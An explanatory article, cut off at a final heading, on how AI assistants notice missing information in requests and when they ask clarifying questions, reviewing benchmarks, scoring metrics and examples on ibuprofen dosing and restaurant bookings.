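# How AI assistants detect missing information and decide whether to ask for it

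## What counts as missing information and as an unnecessary question

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for people who write or speak to it. Their requests seldom include everything the task needs. People leave out a date, a budget or a medicine they take, sometimes because it seems obvious and sometimes because they don't know it matters. The assistant can go ahead without the detail, or it can ask a clarifying question to get it, either before acting or instead of acting. Asking too rarely can lead to mistakes such as booking a restaurant for the wrong evening, while asking too often wastes people's time, usually the user's but sometimes that of a third party such as the restaurant. Most models tend to go ahead without asking. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found that over half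 of 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant lacked critical information, and that the models tested asked about it in fewer than 11% of those cases.

### Two incomplete requests

The request "book dinner for eight on Friday" leaves out the town, the hour, the kind of food, the price, what the guests cannot eat and the name for the reservation. Nobody can book a table without a town and an hour. Only some hosts care about the price, but a nut allergy matters a great deal if a guest has one. The request also leaves out the reason for the dinner, which usually makes no difference to the booking.

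The question "How much ibuprofen can I take?" leaves out the asker's age, the strength of the tablets, how many the asker has already taken today, other medicines, illnesses, pregnancy, and where it hurts. Where it hurts doesn't affect the limit. *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a guidance page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), gives the same limits for headache, toothache and period pain. For most 200 mg tablets, the limit is one or two at a time, up to three times a day, at least four hours apart and no more than six in 24 hours. For 400 mg tablets, it is one at a time and no more than three in 24 hours. Both come to 1,200 mg a day, so an assistant needs to know the strength only if it answers in tablets rather than milligrams. Other missing details could change the answer completely. The NHS warns against taking ibuprofen with naproxen or aspirin, and lists stomach ulcers,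 kidney conditions and pregnancy among the reasons it may not be suitable.

### What makes an omission a gap

An information gap is a detail that is missing from the conversation and would affect what the assistant should say or do. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* They treat a problem as a set of variables linked by constraints, with the values of some variables known. The problem is underspecified if two complete assignments of values both fit what is known but give different answers. Otherwise the answer is known, even if some variables are not.

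Age in the ibuprofen request shows how the test works. A 20-year-old and a 60-year-old have the same limit, and so does a 15-year-old, because the NHS's *How and when to give ibuprofen for children* sets the usual dose for ages 12 to 17 at 200 to 400 mg, up to three times in 24 hours. A ten-year-old gets 300 mg at a time. The missing information is therefore whether the person is under 12, and the exact age matters only if they are.

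Taken literally, this test makes nearly every real request underspecified, because some illness or allergy can always be imagined that would change the answer. Working definitions therefore need a threshold, and researchers have set it in different places. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, who study programming assistants, count information as missing when its absence would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, let trials decide. They delete a detail from a complete task and run an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) several times on what is left. The omission is "outcome-critical" if every run fails, "divergent" if some runs succeed but they end in different states, and "benign" if the agent reliably fills in the detail for itself. To choose what to delete, they have a model score each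 detail at 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it, and then compute

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

On that scale, the calendar date of "Friday" might score 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The town might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 for a user who mostly eats near home, and a strict price limit that the host never mentioned might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. A weakness of using the trials as a definition is that their results depend on the agent, so an omission that is benign for a strong model may be critical for a weaker one.

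A third threshold is what the user cares about. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes each user by a set of preferences and lets the assistant make any reasonable assumption on points outside that set. Two hosts can therefore send the same six-word request and leave out different information. This threshold works for the dinner request because the host knows best what they want. The ibuprofen question needs the expert's standard instead, because a user who has never heard that naproxen matters has no preference about it but still needs the warning.

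A request can look complete even when information is missing. If a host forgets to mention a limit of £30 a head, they will still get a table and won't notice the mistake until they see the menu. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete tasks, found the same pattern. When a constraint was left out, agents finished about as many tasks as before, but every finished run broke that constraint.

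### Ambiguity, and facts the assistant can look up

The dinner request is also ambiguous, since "for eight" can mean eight people or eight o'clock. An ambiguous request has several readings, and the assistant does not know which one the user has in mind. This differs from a missing detail, where the problem is clear but cannot be solved with the information given. *QuestBench* (2025) illustrates this with a sum in which Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the solver must work out how many she has now. The question has only one reading, but the solver cannot answer it without knowing how many eggs she had at first.

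Huang and colleagues argue that ambiguity is easier to spot than missing information, because the competing readings are present in the request while an omission leaves no trace. This seems only partly right, since Pu and colleagues found that agents often made confident and wrong assumptions when details were replaced with vague wording such as "the file", but sometimes noticed that something was missing when the detail was deleted outright. Researchers also draw the boundary between the two loosely. Dutta and colleagues call a query ambiguous whenever more than one valid solution fits it, which includes queries with missing thresholds as well as those with double meanings. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) plant obstacles in programming and database tasks. Of these obstacles, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions,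 such as a request for "Friday the 12th" in a month whose 12th is a Thursday. A question can resolve any of these, so results on "ambiguity" are often relevant to missing information too.

When counting errors, we treat facts that the assistant can look up as available, even if they are absent from the conversation. Examples are Friday's date, a restaurant's opening hours and perhaps the user's home town. How much information a request is missing therefore depends on the assistant's tools. An assistant that can read the user's calendar doesn't need to ask whether Friday evening is free.

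### Four outcomes and three rates

There are four possible outcomes for any detail, depending on whether it both matters and is missing, and whether the assistant asks about it.

| | The assistant asks | The assistant does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| **The detail matters and is missing** | Needed question: "Which town?" when nothing shows where the guests will be | Missed gap: the assistant states the adult limit to someone who also takes naproxen |
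| **The detail does not matter, or is available** | Unnecessary question: "Is it for a headache or a toothache?" | Rightly silent: the assistant works out Friday's date for itself |

A missed gap is a false negative, and an unnecessary question is a false positive. Three rates measure these errors. Recall is the share of important gaps that the assistant asks about. Precision is the share of its questions that concern an important gap. The false-alarm rate is the share of complete requests on which it asks a question.

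Suppose an assistant handles twenty requests. Ten are complete, and the other ten have twelve missing details in total. The assistant asks fifteen questions. Nine are about different missing details, two are unnecessary questions on incomplete requests, and four are unnecessary questions on three of the complete requests. Its recall is 9/12, or 75%, and its precision is 9/15, or 60%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of complete requests on which it asked a question, is 3/10, or 30%. That rate leaves out the two unnecessary questions on incomplete requests.

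If the same assistant received ninety complete requests instead of ten and behaved the same way, its recall and false-alarm rate would not change. However, its needless questions on complete requests would rise from four to thirty-six, and its precision would fall to 9/47, or 19%. A precision figure from a test made up mainly of incomplete requests can therefore overstate the precision of an assistant whose everyday requests are mostly complete.

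Trinh and colleagues measure precision as the share of questions that are relevant and recall as the share of obstacles uncovered. If an agent asks fifty questions and only four are relevant, each uncovering a different one of five obstacles, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. As they write the formula, though, a second question about an obstacle already cleared still counts as relevant, so repeating questions this way doesn't lower precision.

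A single combined score would not show which error an assistant makes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) borrows the distinction between sensitivity and criterion from signal-detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a model distinguishes cases that call for action from those that do not, and the criterion is how much evidence it needs before it acts. The paper describes two models with almost the same accuracy on a test of tool use, though one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. Recall-oriented asking, which means asking on slight suspicion of a gap, applies a low criterion to questions. It catches more gaps but leads to more unnecessary questions, and it does not make the assistant any better at telling which questions are necessary.

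### Kinds of unnecessary question

Some questions are unnecessary because the user has already answered them. Dutta and colleagues found models asking users to confirm correct inferences, reopening settled points in new words, and asking ever finer questions about a point the user had just narrowed. But a question can be worth repeating when new information casts doubt on the earlier answer, such as when a user says she takes no other medicines and later mentions a prescription she collected that morning. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows for such turns by giving its simulated patients new disclosures and corrections to bring up during the consultation.

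Other questions are unnecessary because the assistant could find the answers itself. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw programming agents ask users which files to change when the agents could have learned this from the code. The better agents in that study explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there.

A question is also unnecessary if its answer can't change the result. Where a person hurts doesn't affect the ibuprofen limit, and there is no need to ask whether a party prefers a round table if the host would be happy with any table. This kind of indifference seems to be common in tests. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) used a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and is given the hidden details of the request. It replied "unknown" whenever the request didn't specify the attribute it was asked about, which was the case for roughly two in three questions.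 Questions about the region or city got this reply most often.

The remaining kind of unnecessary question is one the person can't answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives the example of asking a software user about the internal state of the cache manager. The detail may matter very much, but asking the user won't supply it. Rewording the question can sometimes help. For example, few people could state their kidney function as a number, but most would know whether a doctor has ever told them that they have a kidney condition.

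### Judging a question by what the assistant knew

Suppose the assistant asks the ibuprofen user about other medicines, and the user takes none. The question was still sensible even though the answer didn't change the advice, because a different answer would have changed it. Calling the question unnecessary would mean judging it by information the assistant could get only by asking.

Whether a question was unnecessary has to depend on what the assistant knew, or could have found out, when it asked. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Telling all four apart takes three facts: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If the animal is a shark, asking about gills is enough to identify it, so an earlier question about feathers was not needed, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

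The same rule applies when an assistant doesn't ask. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) leaves out of its test any case where only documents hidden from the assistant reveal that a name could refer to several things, because nothing in the user's question would have prompted anyone to ask. An assistant that guesses the right town has still missed a gap. Trinh and colleagues complain that ordinary benchmarks give this lucky guess the same score as a careful question. To avoid rewarding luck in training, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, pick the course of action with the best average result over all the meanings a query might have.

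Tests with a fixed list of hidden preferences find this rule hard to keep. In the scheme of Dutta and colleagues, a question about anything off the user's list is irrelevant, although the assistant had no way of seeing the list. They soften the verdict by dividing the penalty by

I^(1 − r/n),

where I is the number of sensible readings of the query, n the number of preferences on the list and r the number settled so far. With four readings and two preferences, an irrelevant question costs a quarter of a point at the outset, half a point once one preference is settled and a full point once both are. That is a rough allowance for honest uncertainty, and a reasonable one, but it depends on how many questions have already found their mark and not on whether this one was sensible.

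### Alternatives to asking

An assistant that is missing a detail does not have to ask for it. It can look the detail up, assume a value silently, assume one and say so, give an answer that covers each case, act and let the user correct the result, or refuse to proceed.

An assistant should usually try to look up the missing detail first. If that fails, it may fall back on a default assumption, a value it fills in itself, such as half past seven for the dinner. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' replies to incomplete queries into those that show no awareness of the gap, those that state an assumption and those that ask. The first group was the largest for every agent. Users can't distinguish an unstated assumption from a failure to notice the gap, and neither gives them a cue to object. Stating the assumption, as in "I have assumed half past seven", adds only one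 line and gives the user something to correct.

An answer that covers each case works well for the ibuprofen example. Without asking a question, the assistant can give the adult limit for both tablet strengths, add that the dose is different for children under twelve, and name the medicines and conditions that call for a pharmacist's advice first. But this makes the answer longer, and Berant and colleagues note that such answers are cumbersome on a small screen or in speech. Dutta and colleagues regard them as several assumptions made at once. The method is weaker for actions, since an assistant can list three restaurants but can't reasonably book all of them.

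Whether an assistant should act first and accept correction later depends on whether the user can undo the result. Booking a restaurant table on a guess is reasonable if cancellation is free, but not if the booking requires a large deposit. Where a wrong guess could do harm and no answer is safe in every case, the assistant may decline to continue until it has the missing detail, or send the user to someone who can establish it. For example, if a user asks for a child's dose without giving the child's age, the assistant might wait for the age or refer the user to a pharmacist, because a tablet can't be taken back once swallowed.

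## How an assistant finds what is missing

An assistant must notice that a detail is missing before it can ask about it or state an assumption about it. Developers have four main ways to help it notice. They can have the assistant check the request against a list of required fields, work back from the answer to the facts it depends on, write several answers and see whether they differ, or say directly whether it has enough information.

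### A list of required fields

Traditional booking systems use a form, which is a list of fields that a designer drew up in advance. The program fills in whatever fields it can from the user's request, then asks a ready-made question about each required field that is still empty.

Suppose a restaurant form requires a town, a date, an hour, a party size and a name. Given "book dinner for eight on Friday", the program fills in the date and party size, then asks for the town, hour and name. It reliably asks for any required field that is empty, but it won't ask about a nut allergy, because the form has no field for one, or about a £30 limit if price is optional. It also won't check whether "eight" means eight o'clock, because the party-size field already contains a number. The designer could make allergies and price compulsory, but then every host would have to answer those questions, even the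 many with nothing to report.

A branching list avoids some of these needless questions because each answer determines the next question. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a 35-year-old has pain in an arm or hand. The assistant asks where it is worst, and the patient says the hand. It then asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold (no) and whether a finger clicks or catches painfully when it bends (yes), which points to trigger finger. A patient with pain in the forearm would get different questions.

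Models don't always follow such a list well. Huang and colleagues built one of their tests from the decision trees in clinical guidelines and textbooks. Models that asked questions in the tree's order generally reached the right recommendation more often than models that gathered the same facts in another order. Accuracy rose when the researchers supplied all 59 diagnostic charts from the source textbook, but it remained far from perfect. Where a fixed form suits the task, having ordinary software track the empty fields therefore seems safer.

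### Working back from the answer

The second method uses rules that connect facts to the answer. *QuestBench*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT, defines a problem as a set of five things, ⟨X, D, C, A, y⟩. X is the set of variables, D the values each can take, C the constraints that link them, A the values already known, and y the target, which is what the user wants to find out. The problem is underspecified if C and A leave y open. A set of variables is "sufficient" if learning their values would determine y, so the smallest sufficient set gives the shortest list of questions. In the sum about Janet's eggs, the constraint is

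y = x₀ − x₁,

where x₀ is the unknown number she started with and x₁ = 1 the number she ate, so the smallest sufficient set is {x₀}.

A program can find this set by searching backwards from y. It looks up the constraints that contain y, lists their other variables, and does the same for each unknown variable until it reaches facts that the user could supply. It can also test the possible questions one at a time. If s of n possible questions are right, testing them in random order finds a right one after (n + 1)/(s + 1) tries on average. Janet's problem has three options: ask about x₀, ask about x₁, or ask nothing. Only one is right, so finding it takes two tries on average.

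With the NHS rules as constraints, a backward search on the ibuprofen question would find that the answer depends on age, tablet strength, other medicines and illnesses. It would not find where the person hurts, because no rule mentions it. The method typically fails when a relevant rule hasn't been written down. Without the rule about naproxen, for example, the search would miss naproxen. Most everyday requests come with no written rules, so a person or a model has to translate them into rules first, and different translators can produce different rules. When three annotators turned each of the school arithmetic problems in *QuestBench* into equations, they did not always produce the same ones.

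*QuestBench* has four task sets. Each problem needs at most one question, which the model picks from a list of options.

| Task set | What the model has to work out | Best model | Search program, to depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-Q | Whether an imaginary person called Alice has some property, given if-then rules about her | 50% | 99.8% |
| Planning-Q | The shortest way to restack some blocks, given only part of their starting arrangement | 47% | 94% |
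| GSM-Q | A school arithmetic problem in words | 94% | 100% |
| GSME-Q | The same kind of problem in equations | 99% | 100% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve at least one completed version of all 1,150 logic problems but picked the right question for only 37% of them, so the low scores on logic did not come from an inability to do logic. In planning, GPT-4o's accuracy at picking questions rose from 24% on all the problems to 33% on those it could solve, so some of its mistakes did come from weak planning. A likely reason for the gap in logic is that solving a problem means reasoning forward from known facts, while choosing a question means imagining each value an unknown fact might have and checking whether the answer would follow every time.

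### Comparing several guesses

The third method, which needs no list or rules, is to run the same request through a model several times, with some randomness, and compare the full interpretations or answers it produces. If they agree, the assistant goes ahead. If they differ, whatever they differ on may be a gap. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) mentions a method of this kind by Shi and colleagues, who infer ambiguity from several answers to one question. *Zero-Shot and Efficient Clarification Need Prediction in Conversational Search* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses a related search-engine technique as a baseline. It treats a poorly matched collection of retrieved documents as a sign that the query is ambiguous.

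Suppose the assistant writes out the dinner booking in full five times. Four versions are for eight people, at 7, 7.30, 7.30 and 8 o'clock, and the fifth is for two people at 8 o'clock. The versions include three different towns and four kinds of food. The assistant now has reason to ask about the town and the time, as it did with the form. It can also see that "eight" could mean the number of people or the time, which it missed with the form. It may ask about the food too, which is unnecessary if the host would be happy with anything. It still misses the nut allergy and the £30 limit, because it wrote all five versions as if neither existed.

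Drawing more samples is a slow way to find rare details. If one version in fifty would mention an allergy, five samples have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of including one that does. Fifty samples raise the chance to 64% but take ten times the computation, and the assistant must then decide whether one odd version out of fifty matters or is just noise.

Samples can also agree because the model guesses the usual answer, not because the request contains enough information. When Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized Qwen model medical exam cases with only limited information about the patient, it still chose the right answer 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 86% to 91% with full information. A model that can guess this well may repeat the same answer even when the deciding facts are missing. Disagreement doesn't prove that information is missing either, since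 five attempts at a hard sum may differ because the model makes mistakes, which the user can't help with.

### Asking the model outright

The simplest method is to give the model the request and ask whether it is complete. The model answers yes or no, sometimes with a list of what is unclear. Lu and colleagues tested a one-line instruction asking whether the query is vague. Su and Cardie define ambiguity in a longer instruction, then ask the model for a judgment, a brief explanation, and a list of possible interpretations.

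*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) repeats the check during the conversation. Before each question, a separate prompt has the model decide whether to ask another one, and at the end the model writes out the full task as it now understands it. The score is the weighted share of the user's details that this final version gets right:

U = Σ wᵢχᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the importance of detail i, from 0 to 1, and χᵢ is 1 if the final version has it right and 0 if not. If the town, the hour and the nut allergy each have a weight of 1 and the kind of food has 0.5, an assistant that gets everything right except the allergy scores 2.5/3.5, or 71%.

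When this method fails, the threshold is usually too high or too low. In one *QuestBench* test, models had to either solve a problem or reply "not sure". Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o replied "not sure" on 0.7% of all the planning problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 4.6%, although about 42% of the problems were incomplete. Su and Cardie found that other models and prompts make the opposite error and call many complete questions ambiguous.

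A smaller model may be better than a large one at a yes-or-no check of whether a query is ambiguous. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini invent 5,000 queries, half specific and half ambiguous, and trained BERT, a much smaller and older language model, to tell them apart. On a standard set of search queries, BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.6 points higher than that of GPT-4o-mini given six worked examples. The lead is small, and 262 of the 299 queries in that set needed clarification, so a program that always asked would have been right 88% of the time.

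### Counting, naming and collecting missing facts

Huang and colleagues extended *QuestBench*'s approach to problems with several missing facts. Their suite has 5,251 problems in logic, arithmetic, gene regulation, medicine and the game of 20 Questions. Each problem comes in versions that start from the same facts but have different answers, so a model can't do well by guessing the most likely answer. They tested models including GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and smaller open models from the Qwen and gpt-oss families, though stronger models have come out since.

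The first of the three tests measures whether a model can identify how many facts are missing. On logic problems, GPT-5 gave the right number 94% of the time when one fact was missing, 50% when two were and 26% when three were. Models mostly underestimated the number. With two facts missing, they did so over four times as often as they overestimated it. They failed to report any missing facts in only 0.6% of cases, but the published results cover only incomplete problems, so they do not show how often the same models would wrongly report missing facts in complete ones.

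The second test is whether a model can identify which facts are missing. When models could choose freely, none named the exact set in more than 40% of the logic problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Telling them the number helped only modestly. The larger gpt-oss model, set to reason at length, solved 99% to 100% of the problems when it had all the facts, but when told that exactly one was missing, it picked the right one only 33% of the time. *QuestBench* found the same gap between solving problems and asking for the right fact in earlier models. The scoring was stricter than real life, because in problems with one gap, an average of about six different facts would each have settled the answer, and the researchers barred all but one of them.

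In the third test the model holds a dialogue. It asks for one fact at a time, gets the answer, and decides whether to ask again or give its own answer. The main measure, "final sufficiency", is whether the facts it has collected determine the answer, whatever answer it then gives. These are the results for five of the models on the logic problems:

| Model | Enough facts, one missing | Enough facts, two missing | Enough facts, three missing | Asked more than it needed, three missing |
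|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 60% | 41% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 71% | 49% | 28% | 23% |

The models that missed least also asked the most unnecessary questions. With three facts missing, GPT-5 asked 4.7 questions on average and Gemini 3 Flash asked 2.8. The last column slightly exaggerates the contrast, because a model that never collects enough facts can't keep asking questions after it has enough.

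Results also depended heavily on the subject. On the harder of two arithmetic sets, GPT-5-mini collected enough facts every time and almost never asked for one it didn't need. On one of the gene-regulation tasks, with four facts missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough in 91% of cases and GPT-5 in 52%. But on the logic problems with three facts missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro collected enough in only 38% of cases and GPT-5 in 96%. A model that is good at finding gaps in one kind of task may not be good at it in another.

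A bad first question did little harm if the second was good. In that case, 12 of 14 models collected enough facts on the logic problems nearly as often as when their first question was right (within five percentage points). Models also tended to do better when they could spread a fixed number of questions over several turns, since they can use each answer to choose the next question.

In 20 Questions, models quickly worked out the broad category of the hidden object but had trouble separating the last few candidates. GPT-5 identified 54% of common animals, places and foods, while the smaller gpt-oss model identified 17%. When given the same finished dialogue, some models identified the object more reliably than others, so part of the failure came from how models used the answers.

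The dialogue test provides little evidence about whether a model would notice a gap unprompted, because the instructions for the logic and gene regulation problems stated that the initial facts were insufficient. Without that statement, final sufficiency on the logic problems fell by 14 percentage points for the smallest Qwen model tested but did not change measurably for GPT-5-mini.

### Why an absent fact is harder to notice than an ambiguous word

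An assistant can question the word "eight" because it appears in the dinner request, but nothing in the request indicates a nut allergy that the user didn't mention. To notice the omission, the assistant has to compare the request with some idea of what a complete one would contain. Huang and colleagues point out that users seldom know what information the model lacks, and that a model can fill the gap with a likely value and answer confidently. In a long conversation, everything that follows may then depend on that value.

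The design of language models may make missing information harder to find. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best model had an average F1 score of 71%. When the researchers instead inserted foreign lines into poems, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% at finding them. The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others. Attention works by matching against a "key" that belongs to each piece of text, and a deleted line has no key. Consistent with this explanation, scores rose by 36% on average when the researchers put a placeholder where each deleted line had been.

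The placeholder result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker would make the task easier for almost any reader. The models also dated from early 2025, and they had the original document to compare with, which an assistant reading a request does not. Still, the result suggests that old-fashioned forms work well because an empty box labelled "hour" shows on the page that the hour is missing.

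Agents notice some kinds of missing information more easily than others. *AM-Bench* compared vague and missing versions of three things: a task's goal, its context (such as which file to use) and its constraints. Missing information lowered success more than vague information in all three. The researchers then estimated what would have happened if every agent that asked a question had received the full instructions. On that estimate, agents with no stated goal would have done better than agents with a vague one, which suggests that agents notice a missing goal fairly easily. When constraints were missing, agents still finished about as many tasks but broke the unstated rules, and the questions they asked would have prevented few of those violations. A missing constraint doesn't stop the work, so the agent has less reason to look for it.

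### Recognising a gap without acting on it

A model may recognise that a request is incomplete and answer it anyway. Su and Cardie tested this with 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA collection, of which 575 were ambiguous. Some of these lacked a detail, such as the year in "Who was the president?" Ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, first judged whether each question was ambiguous and then, separately, answered it as they normally would. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but when answering them it asked for clarification on 0.5%. No model asked on more than 5% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most, did so slightly more often on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. Supplying Wikipedia passages made most models ask even less.

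The title of the paper, *Knowing but Not Showing*, somewhat overstates what the models knew. GPT-4o also called 62% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. GPT-4 looked like its opposite, flagging 15% of the ambiguous questions and 6% of the others. Signal-detection theory measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations and a d′ of zero means no ability to tell the two kinds apart. By this measure the two models are almost equal, at 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for GPT-4. Both values are low, and what separates the models is mainly how readily they say "ambiguous". Some of the apparent false alarms may be fair, because the dataset counts a question as unambiguous if it has one clear reading given the accompanying passages, which the models did not have in this comparison. Even so, the difference between judging and asking is far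 too large for these doubts to explain away.

Newer models that act as agents show the same split. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) observed models on a simulated shopping site when the instructions did not say what to buy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged in 920 of 960 actions that requirements were missing, yet all 920 depended on the missing details. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it had no goal, but it treated a colour it had picked earlier as the user's request and bought the item without checking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that research agents that stated their assumptions did not reliably give better answers.

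Recognizing only that some information is missing seems to help little. Huang and colleagues searched the reasoning that models wrote before their first question for general remarks that more information was needed and for mentions of particular facts to ask about. On the logic problems, the general remarks had almost no relation to whether a model went on to collect enough facts. Models whose plans concentrated on the facts that mattered did better, even after the researchers controlled for the model and the problem's difficulty.

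Some models stop asking questions too early but can continue when pushed. Huang and colleagues gave models logic problems with three missing facts and rejected any answer that came before the model had asked three questions. This raised the share of dialogues in which Qwen3-30B-Thinking collected enough information from 28% to 53%. GPT-5-mini, which seldom stopped too early, barely changed. The software around a model can also affect how often it asks. *AM-Bench* ran five models in four "harnesses", the programs that manage a model's context and tools, and found that how often agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models.

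## Measuring missed gaps and unnecessary questions

Counting the gaps an assistant missed requires a list of what was missing. Ordinary conversations don't come with one, so test designers create it. They take a request that contains everything the task needs, remove some details, record what they removed, and give the assistant a way to ask questions. A removed detail that the assistant never asks about counts as a missed gap, and a question about anything else counts as unnecessary.

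Suppose the full request is for a table for eight in Leeds at half past seven on Friday, for at most £30 a head. The test designers delete the town and the price limit. If the assistant asks "Which town?", it gets the answer "Leeds", but asking "Do you need parking?" gets no useful answer and lowers its score.

### How HiL-Bench hides details

Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, built HiL-Bench from two existing collections of tasks. In one, an agent repairs a large software project, and in the other, it answers a question by writing a database query. They took 150 tasks from each, and trained annotators planted three to five obstacles in every task, for a total of 1,131. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a quick stop is. Another task is about "overcrowded" schools, though nothing in the database defines the word.

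The annotators had to write obstacles that were hard to resolve without asking. The answer could not appear anywhere the agent might look, and it could not be a common default such as three retries, because an experienced developer would guess that. Solving one obstacle also could not reveal the answer to another. The researchers then tested models on each task and kept it only if models that could not ask solved it at most 5% of the time, and at least one model solved it nearly 90% of the time when given the missing facts. If a model fails a task that passes both checks, the likely cause is therefore poor questions rather than the difficulty of the work.

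The agent asks questions through a tool, where a second language model compares each question with the record and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". Judged against human labels, 97% of the questions this model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. It rejects very broad questions and gives at most one stored answer per question, so an agent can't complete a task by asking whether there is anything else it should know.

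### Ask-F1 and the first results

The main score combines precision and recall:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, so it stays close to the smaller one. For the agent described earlier, which found four of five obstacles with fifty questions, Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. A simple average would be 44%.

These results for the four models in the main experiment come from the paper's results table. A few figures in the paper's text differ slightly.

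| Model | Database: recall | Database: precision | Database: Ask-F1 | Software: recall | Software: precision | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

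The two GPT models missed most gaps because they asked so few questions. On database tasks, which contain four obstacles on average, GPT-5.3-Codex asked one question per task and GPT-5.4 asked 1.7. Gemini and Claude found about the same share of obstacles as each other on these tasks, but Gemini asked 6.6 questions per task and Claude asked 4.5. On software tasks, Claude asked about as often as it did on database tasks, and only a quarter of its questions were relevant.

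As the first section noted, the formula wrongly counts a repeated question about a cleared obstacle as relevant. This seems to have made little difference here. If agents never repeated themselves, recall would equal questions per task times precision, divided by obstacles per task. For Claude on the database tasks, that is 4.5 × 0.543 / 3.99, or 61%, which matches the recall the researchers report. The other models' figures match about as closely.

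An agent had to clear every obstacle to solve a task, so a single missed gap could make it fail. The four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they were given all the facts, but 5% to 39% when they had to ask. Claude's 39% is roughly what we would expect from its recall. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four obstacles finds all four in about 14% of attempts, and succeeds at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time.

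An agent finds most of these gaps only after it starts work. For example, it may have to open a database to learn that there are seven similar rating columns and that it needs to know which one the user means. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with the question tool but no way to inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, which are often in the wording of the task.

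### Newer scores

Later models do better. In the fuller results that accompany the paper, GPT-5.5 has the best Ask-F1 across both kinds of task, at 53%, and its precision and recall are also 53%. Kimi K2.6 has higher precision, at 62%, but its recall is only 29%.

Trinh and colleagues also keep a public leaderboard. In late 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 59.0. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts, because the weakest older models' leaderboard scores are close to their results on that measure in the paper and well below their Ask-F1 scores. Some of the rise since the paper may come from changes to the test, because Claude Opus 4.6 has 38 on the leaderboard and 24 in the paper. Even so, the top models now solve about as many tasks by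 asking as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it had every fact from the start.

A model has to find most of the gaps to solve that many tasks, so recall must have risen a great deal. The leaderboard figures don't measure precision, because an agent can ask unnecessary questions and still solve the task.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, provides some evidence on precision. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and 23% concerned no requirement at all. The 24% figure probably understates how many questions were appropriate, because some users had asked to review the work before the agent acted. Agents asked questions in 78% of those runs, mostly to confirm. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out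 the most, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs.

### VagueBench: the same query with and without its details

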